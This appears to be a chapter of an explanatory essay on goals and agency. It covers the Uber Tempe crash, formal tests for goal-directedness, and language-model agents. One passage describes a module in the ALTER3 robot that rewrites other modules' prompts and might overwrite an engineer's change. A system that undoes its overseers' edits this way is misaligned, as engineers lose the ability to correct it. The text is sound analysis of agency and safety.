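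Uber wanted to develop the software quickly and test it on real roads. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording easier, so Uber gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber had evidence that the rules were not enough. Uber also used moving dummies to train its operators to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. People at Uber knew about this danger but had not prepared the path predictor for it.

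Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a car with a person inside. The federal highway safety agency invited companies to send in safety assessments, but it neither required nor evaluated them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had sent one in, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The federal agency traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. The car in Tempe did some of the driver's work, so neither regulator's usual methods covered it well.

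### Finding hazards before an accident

Engineers also use STAMP to look for dangers in a design before anyone gets hurt. In this method, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), they draw the hierarchy of controllers. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it for too long. Then they look for why a controller might make any of these errors, such as a false model or missing feedback.

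For the command "brake hard", the answers might begin like this:

| Dangerous use of the command | Possible result | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software withholds it | The car hits a person at nearly full speed | The rules allow hard braking only if it prevents the crash |
| The software gives it needlessly | The car behind runs into the test car | The software mistakes a harmless object for a hazard |
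| The software gives it too late | The car cannot stop in time | The software waits for an operator who is looking away |

The second row explains why Uber's engineers did not make the software brake for every possible hazard. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not report whether unnecessary braking caused any of these. The third row requires treating the operator as part of the system. An analyst who examined only the software might consider the delay a sensible precaution against false alarms.

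Such a table is easy to fill in after a crash. The main evidence that the method finds causes a search for failures would miss comes from accidents in which nothing failed. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer had just added the catalyst and begun to increase the flow of water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It therefore kept the water at a low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

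Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, so more reliable valves would not have helped. The design lacked a requirement that the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

Leveson gives other cases of this kind. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software treated sensor noise as a sign that it had touched down. On an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem found in flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, not from either version. Adding the second version caused these problems, though an engineer who thinks only about failures would probably add one to make the aircraft safer.

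These cases show convincingly that interactions between working parts can cause accidents. They are weaker evidence for Leveson's method, because she chose them to support her model and already knew how they had ended. Older methods are also less limited than she sometimes implies. An engineer drawing a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, could start from "catalyst flows without enough water" and find the same problem with the valve order. The NTSB identified most of the problems at Uber without using STAMP. A better test would be to have two teams analyse the same new design using different methods, and later compare the problems each team listed with the accidents and near misses that occurred.

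### Meaningful human control

STAMP explains why controls did not prevent an accident, but not whether anyone had enough control to be morally responsible for it. That question became urgent in debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. Many demanded that weapons stay under "meaningful human control", and philosophers then had to explain what such control requires.

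In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control, which they also apply to machines such as self-driving cars. The first, *tracking*, requires that a system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, *tracing*, requires that what the system does can always be traced to at least one person involved in its design or operation who properly understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it.

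A car with nobody at the wheel could in principle satisfy both conditions. Putting a person in the driver's seat would not satisfy either condition if that person could not influence the car.

The car in Tempe did not meet the tracking condition. Everyone who designed or deployed it had a strong moral reason not to run people over, wherever they crossed the road. The software responded to this reason only in part, because its path predictor had no goal to assign to someone crossing away from a crosswalk. It responded more reliably to the wish to avoid needless hard braking. When it calculated that it could not prevent the collision, it had no rule favoring a slower impact over a faster one, though any of its designers would surely have said a slower impact was better.

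Uber relied on the operator to respond to the reasons that the software missed, which required an ability that people largely lack. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that "humans are very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. With an attentive operator, the car and the person together might have met the condition, at least on most trips, but the condition concerns how the whole system is disposed to respond.

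Tracing is harder to judge, though the operator is the obvious candidate. The NTSB found that she had been trained, understood how the software worked, and knew that Uber prohibited phones. She could have prevented the crash, and she chose to put the phone where she could see it. This seems enough to make her responsible for not watching the road, but it does not make her responsible for the delay in braking, the missing second operator or the disabled Volvo system, because she decided none of these.

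The engineers who wrote the braking rules understood them, but they relied on other people to keep the operator alert. The head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. Each decision can be traced to somebody, but there is no sign that anyone understood how the decisions would combine. The operator may be enough for tracing if it requires only one responsible person in the chain, but if it requires someone who understood the danger posed by the whole system, apparently nobody qualifies. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* requires a system *designed* so that tracing is always possible, which favours the stricter reading, because finding someone to blame after a crash does not show that the company designed its system that way.

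### Blame and boundaries

Critics of explanations like these worry that they spread blame too thinly. If the software designers, the operator, the managers, the state and the federal government all contributed, each can blame the others, and an operator who watched television at work may start to look like a victim of circumstances. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, criticised nearly all of these parties in a statement attached to the report. He also criticised the pedestrian, who had crossed illegally and had a large amount of methamphetamine in her blood.

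Leveson answers that assigning blame and preventing the next accident are different tasks. US law makes a similar separation. The NTSB does not determine fault, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This is a good reply, but victims' families and the public are also entitled to an answer about blame. A system-level account can help with that if it names specific duties. For example, "Supervisors should have checked the recordings each week" identifies people who could have done something. The NTSB's repeated conclusion that the company had an inadequate safety culture is probably true, but it spreads the fault across everyone without assigning anyone a definite part. Blame also need not be a fixed quantity, and a manager's negligence does not reduce the operator's.

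The other main objection is that the analyst decides where the hierarchy ends. Leveson complains that the choice of a root cause is arbitrary, but her own levels are open to the same complaint. The hierarchy for Tempe in the table above runs from the brakes to the regulators. It leaves out the city, which had laid bricks in an X on the median. The bricks looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet further on. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. An analyst from the city's road department might have started with the median, and one who studied corporate finance might have included Uber's investors.

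A defender can reply that one can add a level without withdrawing what one said about the others. Calling the operator the root cause implies that the braking rules were not, but one account can include both the bricks and the braking rules. One test of whether a level belongs in the hierarchy is whether a change there would have made the accident less likely. A second operator in Uber's car clearly would have. It is unclear whether changing the bricks would have, because the investigators could not determine how the woman had reached the middle of the road.

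The boundary still depends partly on what the analyst can change, just as the list of a machine's working parts depends on which activity we want to explain. This does little harm if the analyst says where the boundary is and why, but it matters more when the analyst stands to gain from its placement. A car company that ends its investigation at the operator, or an operator's lawyer who begins with the company, may accurately describe every level they include while leaving out others.

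## Grid-world tests: inferring goals from behaviour and intervention

Researchers who want a general test for goals often start with an object that moves one square at a time across a simulated board called a *grid world*. They know every rule of the board, so they can calculate how well each hypothesis about the object fits its movements. In some tests they only observe the object, and in others they change the board and check whether the object then behaves differently.

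### Ten steps to the right

Suppose an object moves ten squares to the right and arrives at a red balloon. At each step it could have gone up, down, left or right. This path has very different probabilities under three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Probability of ten steps to the right |
|---|---|
| It wants the balloon and takes the best step 90% of the time | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 |
| It moves at random | 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095 |
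| It always moves right | 1 |

Bayes' rule converts these numbers into probabilities for the hypotheses by multiplying each number by the hypothesis's prior probability, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If all three hypotheses were equally likely at the start, "always right" now has a probability of 74% and the goal-seeker 26%. The straight path practically rules out random movement, but it doesn't show that the object has a goal.

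To find out more, the observer has to change the situation. If a wall is in the way, a goal-seeker will go round it, while an object that always moves right will keep pushing against it. But a device that turns upwards whenever it meets a wall might also get round. Moving the balloon to the left is a better test, because neither the object nor the device can respond to the move.

### Agents and devices

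Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method. They describe a *device* by a rule that gives its output for each input, and an *agent* by what it tries to achieve. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

Here *M*ₐ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible agents, and *M*_d is the same average over many possible devices.

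Orseau and colleagues use a grid world in which a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to whether the square ahead is empty or holds a wall or a particular balloon. This gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ fixed rules, and they also allow partly random rules. An agent wants one of the four balloons and usually takes the best step towards it, with an unknown error rate.

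Averaging reverses the result for the ten steps to the right. The "always right" rule predicts them perfectly, but most devices would do something else. If the object was already moving right, it has an empty square ahead for nine steps and the balloon ahead for the last one. The average probability over devices is 1/220 for the nine steps and 1/4 for the last, which makes 1/880 for the whole path. For an agent that wants the red balloon, the average over error rates is 1/11. If the other three balloons lie in other directions, the average over all four goals is about 1/44. The method therefore favours an agent by 20 to 1, although "always right" beat the goal-seeker in the simpler comparison. The results differ for the same path because the observer has spread the initial probability differently.

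The table shows the factors by which the method favoured one description over the other for the paths that Orseau and colleagues tried. These factors are calculated from the probabilities they report.

| Path | Better description | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | About 300 million |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | About 100 billion |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 900 |
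| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 100,000 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The slow route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely lead there. The method can therefore detect goal-seeking even when the agent is clumsy.

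Other results depend on the researchers' assumptions about agents. On one path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The method favoured an agent by a factor of about 700 trillion if agents could change their goals, and a device by about a trillion if they could not. The method could not have concluded that the object that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, because avoiding walls was not among the four possible goals. It also has no category other than agent and device. It classified the random path as a device, although a model that gives each direction a probability of a quarter would have predicted the path about 20 times better than the average device did.

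Any agent can also be described as a device, since some rule gives the same outputs, so the method tests which description is simpler. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The agent description is much simpler for the neural network that proposed moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but describing its reactions would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

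### Changing what actions do

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would be strange to say that the rock is trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that a test for agency should not rely only on what a system actually does. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

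The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The experimenter can now change the ice or the placing of the cheese, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

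| Chance of moving the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that wants the cheese and a mouse that always chooses right will both choose right in the first case. In the other two cases, the mouse that wants the cheese will choose left, while the other will still choose right.

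Kenton and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. It starts with three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a *mechanism*, which is the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position, for example, includes how slippery the ice is. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Hold everything fixed except one variable or mechanism, vary that one, and record what else responds. The choice affects the position, and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. The mouse's rule for choosing responds to both the ice and the placing of the cheese.
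2. Make getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse now stops adapting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese.
3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse now stops adapting to the placing of the cheese as well, so it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about.
4. Label the choice as a decision and the cheese as what the decision is for. The position is neither.

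An observer who only saw the mouse reach the right-hand square could not have told whether it wanted the cheese or the square.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the algorithm labels every variable correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents choose the best option after every change and never change their rule without a reason. The proof therefore doesn't cover a mouse that often makes mistakes. The experimenter must also be able to alter each mechanism at will, which is easy in a simulation but usually impossible in an office.

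A thermostat fails this test, although it passed Powers's, because it would cool a cold room if somebody replaced its heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They treat programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, in the same way. Once training stops, the policy usually cannot adapt to a new effect of its actions, but training would have produced a different policy if that effect had been present.

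This definition is useful for locating the goal because it explains why a thermostat's behaviour suits heaters so well. Oddly, though, it also means that a few lines of code could make the thermostat an agent by itself. An engineer could program it to try both settings each morning and keep whichever brings the room closer to the set point, so that it would also work with a cooler. Yet the new thermostat would have the same set point as the old one and, in a normal house, behave almost identically. The definition seems to capture how flexibly a system pursues a goal better than whether it has one.

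### Measuring how far a goal predicts behaviour

The two tests so far sort systems into kinds. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

They express the goal as a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number. To turn the goal into a prediction, they need a model of how something that pursues *U* would behave. It should not have to be perfect, so they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they use the most random policy that achieves it, in order to assume as little else as possible. For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, these policies have the form

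π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_*d*′ exp(β · E[*U* | *d*′, *s*])

where E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the average utility that follows from the decision. The number β measures how strongly the policy favours better options. If β is 0, the policy is random, and the policy approaches perfection as β grows. The score of the observed policy π, with *n* options to choose from, is

MEG_*U*(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

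For several decisions, one adds up the terms before taking the maximum.

MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse, but this one sees which side the cheese is on and doesn't slip. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is log 2, which makes exp(β) equal to 2 and exp(−β) equal to a half, so the model predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then

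0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing would give log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Because the score measures evidence, it can be higher in a larger problem with more choices. About 24 trials with the 80% mouse would typically multiply the odds in favour of this model over random movement by 100.

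The same formula gives scores for other mice, and shows what happens to them if the cheese never moves.

| Behaviour | Cheese equally often on either side | Cheese always on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes right gets the top score if the cheese is always on the right, because the formula compares the goal only with random movement. When the cheese moves, the mouse's score drops to zero. The measure therefore distinguishes this mouse from one that seeks the cheese only if the trials include situations where the two would behave differently. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always seeks it, though MacDermott and colleagues point out that avoidance could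 be given a negative score instead.

They also tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid called CliffWorld, in which wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff between it and its goal. As they made a good policy more random, its score fell towards zero. The score of the best policy also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to several, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that anything is trying to succeed. But the score stayed high when they used a small neural network to find the goal that best explained the policy, because the network could represent a narrower goal, reaching the nearest of the squares, at which the policy did very well.

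The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the observer counts a system's own actions as outcomes, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it produces would reveal little. A system may also get a low score because nobody thought to measure the outcome it pursues.

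A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues shows how hard it is to identify a final goal in this way. If the mouse's choices affect the cheese only through an intermediate state, such as the final positions of the mouse and the cheese, the mouse scores at least as highly for that state as for getting the cheese. The score alone therefore can't show that the mouse wants the cheese rather than the arrangement that leads to it. Kenton and colleagues can tell these apart in their example because they cut the link between the position and the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions may help distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour seen so far.

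### Several readings of one machine

The tests so far give little information about what a system believes. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs*, consider machines whose internal state changes with each input and determines the next output. As in the later theorem about regulators by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, an observer reads each internal state as a belief about the world, but here the machine also has a goal. The reading is consistent only if the beliefs change by Bayes' rule after each input and each output is the best one given the current belief and a fixed goal.

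Imagine a machine with two internal states, L and R. A sensor reports the smell of cheese from the left or the right. The machine enters the matching state and moves that way. An observer might try these readings:

- *The cheese stays where it is, the sensor is right 80% of the time, and the machine wants the cheese.* One smell from the right should make the machine 80% sure that the cheese is there. A second should make it 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94% sure. But the machine is in state R both times, and one state can't stand for two different beliefs, so this reading fails.
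- *The cheese lands on a random side before each smell, and everything else is as before.* State R now always stands for being 80% sure that the cheese is on the right. Moving right is the best choice, so this reading is consistent.
- *The cheese lands on a random side, the sensor is wrong 80% of the time, and the machine wants to avoid the cheese.* State R now stands for being 80% sure that the cheese is on the left. Moving right is again the best choice, so this reading is also consistent.

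The machine would behave the same way under either of the last two readings, so no sequence of smells and movements could separate them. An observer can test the sensor and find that it is usually right, but this favours the second reading only if the observer also assumes that the machine's beliefs are roughly true. Dennett had accepted the same circularity between belief and desire, and relied on a similar assumption to deal with it.

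Simon McGregor and colleagues proved in *Formalising the Intentional Stance* (2024) that every system can be interpreted as having something like beliefs and desires, though the interpretation may be trivial. For example, if an interpretation assigns equal value to every outcome, anything the system does counts as optimal. We therefore learn very little from the existence of a consistent interpretation. An informative one has to rule out some behaviour, and an observer who prefers one informative interpretation to another needs a reason.

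### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG describes how well a model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. No route is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering aimlessly both score zero under MEG. This is a new version of Taylor's objection about buried treasure that does not exist. It shows that a score from a single situation can miss a goal, but not that the goal is a matter of opinion, because the two mice will soon behave differently if an experimenter puts cheese back in the grid. MacDermott and colleagues had already warned that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack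 of goal-directedness, and Rajcic and Søgaard count the case among the problems that researchers could easily fix.

They put more weight on how precisely one specifies a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or anything yellow. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. Someone who wants to win a tennis match may want to win it by a certain margin. For any description of a goal, one can add another condition the system has met every time so far and ask whether it is part of the goal.

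Further experiments can answer some of these questions. If the mouse ignores a yellow sponge, it doesn't want just anything yellow. But there is always another condition to test, and some questions may have no answer. If a simple mouse has never met buffalo cheese, it may contain nothing that settles whether it wants cheese or buffalo cheese. A defender of measurement can reply that measurements of length are never exact either, and nobody concludes that length is subjective. The comparison is fair when one description is a rougher version of the other, as "the mouse wants food" is of "the mouse wants cheese", but not when the two describe different goals, such as "cheese" and "yellow things", because measuring the old behaviour more precisely won't show which is right.

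Looking inside the system may not avoid this difficulty. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to recognise policies that came from pursuing rewards. In small simulated environments, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was; reward-seeking policies did so less often. They also tried the method on a language model's internal activity, with some success. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different internal structures can produce the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, whose language model classifier used activity, not weights. Weights are especially hard to classify because the units in a network's hidden layers can be reordered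 without changing what the network does.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general claim. They start from a common definition, on which an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging each of these:

- *Where the boundary is.* A person who feels the way with a stick may or may not include the stick.
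- *Which variables to use in tracing causes.* Kenton and colleagues found that their own labels depend on this. If one leaves the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the algorithm reports that the mouse is after its position.
- *What counts as a meaningful goal.* A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- *What counts as adapting.* A fixed table gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts in one sense. It always gives the same output for the same input, so in another sense it does not.

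Abel and colleagues call these four choices together a *reference frame* and conclude that a system has or lacks agency only relative to such a frame. They have not yet defined a frame mathematically or formally proved this conclusion.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that this makes agency a property of somebody's perspective and not of the system. They also think behaviour is a poor guide to agency, because a very good poker player can lose through bad luck. They propose looking at how a system processes information. Class I systems only react, Class II systems also have a memory, and Class III systems change their own rules in response to what has happened. Only Class III systems could be agents, though not all of them are.

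The observer still has to make choices when applying this criterion. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although engineers normally use both names for the same kind of device. A thermostat with an integral term could also fall into different classes, depending on how an engineer describes it. Its response to the same temperature changes with its running total. One engineer might call the total a memory that a fixed rule uses, while another might call it a rule that changes with experience.

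A property can be relative to a frame without being subjective. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and neither is a matter of opinion. Likewise, anyone who uses the same utility function and trials will calculate a score of 0.19 for the 80% mouse. The score is still information about the mouse, because a different mouse would get a different score. Kagan and colleagues are right that "this system is an agent" is incomplete if its truth depends on a frame, but naming the frame completes it.

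Abel and colleagues may go too far in calling the choices arbitrary. They themselves suggest that researchers might prefer frames that predict or explain more, which would make some choices better than others. The comparison with speed is also limited, because physicists have equations for converting a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a general rule for converting one boundary's goals into another's.

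### Moving the boundary between modules

The choice of boundary matters most when a system's modules could plausibly count as separate systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common reinforcement learning design with two modules. The *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the *actor* takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose going left earns 2 points and going right earns 5. The critic has learned this, so the actor goes right. The experimenter then changes the world so that going right earns only 1 point.

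| Boundary | What happens to the critic's predictions | What the actor does | What the system seems to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the actor only | The experimenter holds them at 2 and 5 | Still goes right | A high prediction from the critic |
| Around both modules | The critic learns the new rewards | Switches to left | A high reward |

In the first row, the critic is part of the actor's surroundings. Given a graph with separate variables for the two modules, the algorithm finds two agents. The actor's goal is a high prediction for its action, and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction. Given a coarser graph with only the action, its effects and the reward, the algorithm finds one agent whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate, at different levels of detail.

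A third graph, which treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mere mechanism, fails the test. The actor changes its rule when the experimenter changes how its actions affect the predicted score, so the test requires the actor to be an agent too. Someone who relied on this graph would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world, because the critic's only goal is to predict correctly. The observer chooses the variables, and the experiments then determine which labels fit them.

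The algorithm can also merge systems that most people would treat as separate. If a person and a robot work towards exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope to correct it, but they will need another basis for separating the two, such as what each can remember.

The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can run through a single neural network. Abel and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, in which one observer counts all of a network's layers as the agent, while another counts only the last few and treats the earlier ones as surroundings. Jiang showed that important quantities, including which policy is best, can depend on this choice.

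In the delivery robot that mistook shadows for obstacles, the modules are easier to separate. If the boundary goes around the whole robot, it seems to want to stay in the sun. If the camera module counts as part of the surroundings, the rest of the robot wants to reach door 12 and has a map that wrongly marks shady paths as blocked. Both accounts predict the same routes on an ordinary day. But if an engineer replaces the camera module with one that handles shadows correctly, the second account predicts that the robot will drive through the shade, while the first gives no reason to expect a change.

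## Language model agents: model, prompt, memory and tools

Remote Agent's goals were stored in a file, in a format its programmers had designed. An agent built around a language model receives its goals as ordinary sentences, such as a request to build the highest possible tower. Engineers can read the sentences and all the software that passes them along, but a neural network interprets them, using billions of settings that came from training.

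### One pass of the loop

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, describe a simple agent of this kind that stacks simulated blocks. It has five parts:

- The *model* takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Software draws one piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete.
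- The *prompt* is the text that tells the model about the task and the actions it can request.
- The *memory* is a transcript of the run so far. The model keeps nothing between replies, so it has to receive the whole transcript again each time.
- The *tools* carry out actions, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. The model requests one by writing its name in angle brackets.
- The *scaffold* is the ordinary software around the model that supplies the prompt, the memory, the tools and the loop in which everything runs.

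In one run, the task was to build the highest tower from two of four blocks, using a measuring tool that gave only rough readings. The first pass of the loop went like this:

1. The scaffold sent the prompt to the model.
2. The model wrote that it should measure all the blocks, and requested a measurement of block a.
3. The scaffold found the request in the reply and ran the tool, which returned 9.68 cm.
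4. The scaffold added the reply and the reading to the transcript, checked whether the run was over, and began the next pass.

After ten measurements, including four of block a and four of block d, the model requested that d be placed on top of a. Blocks a and d were the two tallest.

The instruction at the start of the transcript is a represented goal because the model reads it on every pass. The model supplies the probabilities, a random draw selects the words, and the scaffold's rules determine which words count as an action, so no single part picks the next action. The scaffold also ends the run when two blocks form a tower or the run has gone on too long.

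### Swapping the parts

One way to look for the part that has the goal is to replace each part in turn. The table gives the expected effects for the block-stacking agent.

| Part replaced | Example of a change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Ask for the lowest tower | The agent stacks the two shortest blocks |
| Model | Use another company's model | The agent tries to build the same tower, but measures more or less carefully |
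| Memory | Send only the latest reading | The agent cannot compare the blocks |
| Tools | Remove the measuring tool | The agent has to guess |

Only the new prompt gives the agent a different goal. This shows that the change in prompt accounts for the change in goal, but not that the prompt itself has the goal. The same sentence would have no effect in a file that nothing opened, and it might have none on a model that had learned only Finnish.

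The wording of the instruction also matters, whereas the names of Remote Agent's goal entries did not. Replacing "tower" with an invented word throughout a language model's prompt might change the agent's behavior, because the model learned from its training text what people usually mean by a tower. The prompt therefore contains only part of what determines the goal.

Some tendencies probably stay with the model whatever the prompt. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also train models to keep their outputs short, which could conflict with measuring blocks carefully. If an agent measured too little under every prompt and in every scaffold, we could reasonably attribute the habit to the model.

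A scaffold can also change the instructions while it runs. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot, ALTER3, with more than 20 modules that run at the same time without a central loop, rather like those of Brooks's robots. Many of the modules call a language model. One takes a camera image and outputs a description of what it would want to do in that scene. Another rewrites the prompts of important modules in response to reports on the whole system, so it might overwrite an engineer's change to one of those prompts.

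Maruyama and colleagues ran the robot ALTER3 for 14 hours at an exhibition in Venice and reported that personality traits emerged. The robot's autobiography is weak evidence for this, since a language model will write a fluent autobiography for almost any character when prompted.

### The model, the assembly, or neither

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the whole assembly can have beliefs and desires. Their main example is the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town, Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. As it moves around, it adds observations to its memory. A language model rates their importance, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident,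 asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini show that this agent satisfies several rival theories of desire:

- On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The invitations fit this pattern.
- On Dennett's theory, it is enough that the intentional stance predicts the agent's behaviour well. Without the party, the agent's many conversations would seem unrelated.
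- On a third theory, a desire is an internal representation that has a meaning and causes behaviour. A sentence in the agent's memory has a meaning and affects its plans.

They accept that some theories, such as those that require conscious experience, give a different answer. They also doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

Their argument is persuasive because it doesn't depend on one theory, but it has trouble with groups of people. They do not want to conclude that a company such as Microsoft really has desires, so they add a condition, which they illustrate with a marionette. A marionette has no desires, however complicated its movements, because the explanation of each movement includes the puppeteer's thoughts about it. Likewise, if Microsoft sues Google, the explanation includes a lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

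This condition could count against the party planner too. A language model writes the planner's actions, and if the model has beliefs about what the planner will do next, it is in the puppeteer's position. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore need the model to lack such beliefs. Their doubt that its desires are stable is not enough, because a puppeteer does not need stable desires.

Everitt and colleagues call goal-directedness an intrinsic property of models because the models they tested ranked in roughly the same order on several tasks. This is good evidence that models differ in how persistently they pursue a goal, but it doesn't show that a particular goal belongs to the model, since the same model will build one high tower or two equal ones depending on the prompt.

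A third position is that there is no fact about whether a goal belongs to the model or to the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard's view that goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder suggests this position. On this view, "the model wants to hold a party" and "the agent wants to hold a party" describe the same events with different boundaries around the system, and neither is the correct description.

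But the two statements lead to different predictions when someone moves or removes parts. If the goal belongs to the model, the model should still try to arrange parties when it is put in a new scaffold and given a new description. If the goal belongs to the assembly, it should disappear when someone deletes the sentences about the party from the agent's memory. The second prediction is much more plausible for the party, while the first is more plausible for a habit of giving short answers. People who only wanted to predict or change what the agent does would have little left to disagree about once they agreed on the results of all such changes.

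Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have another reason to ask. They want to know whether things can go well or badly for an AI system, so it matters how many systems there are. The residents of Smallville all used the same model, so they could count as one possible subject or many. Experiments with prompts would not settle which count is right.

### Separating effort from ability

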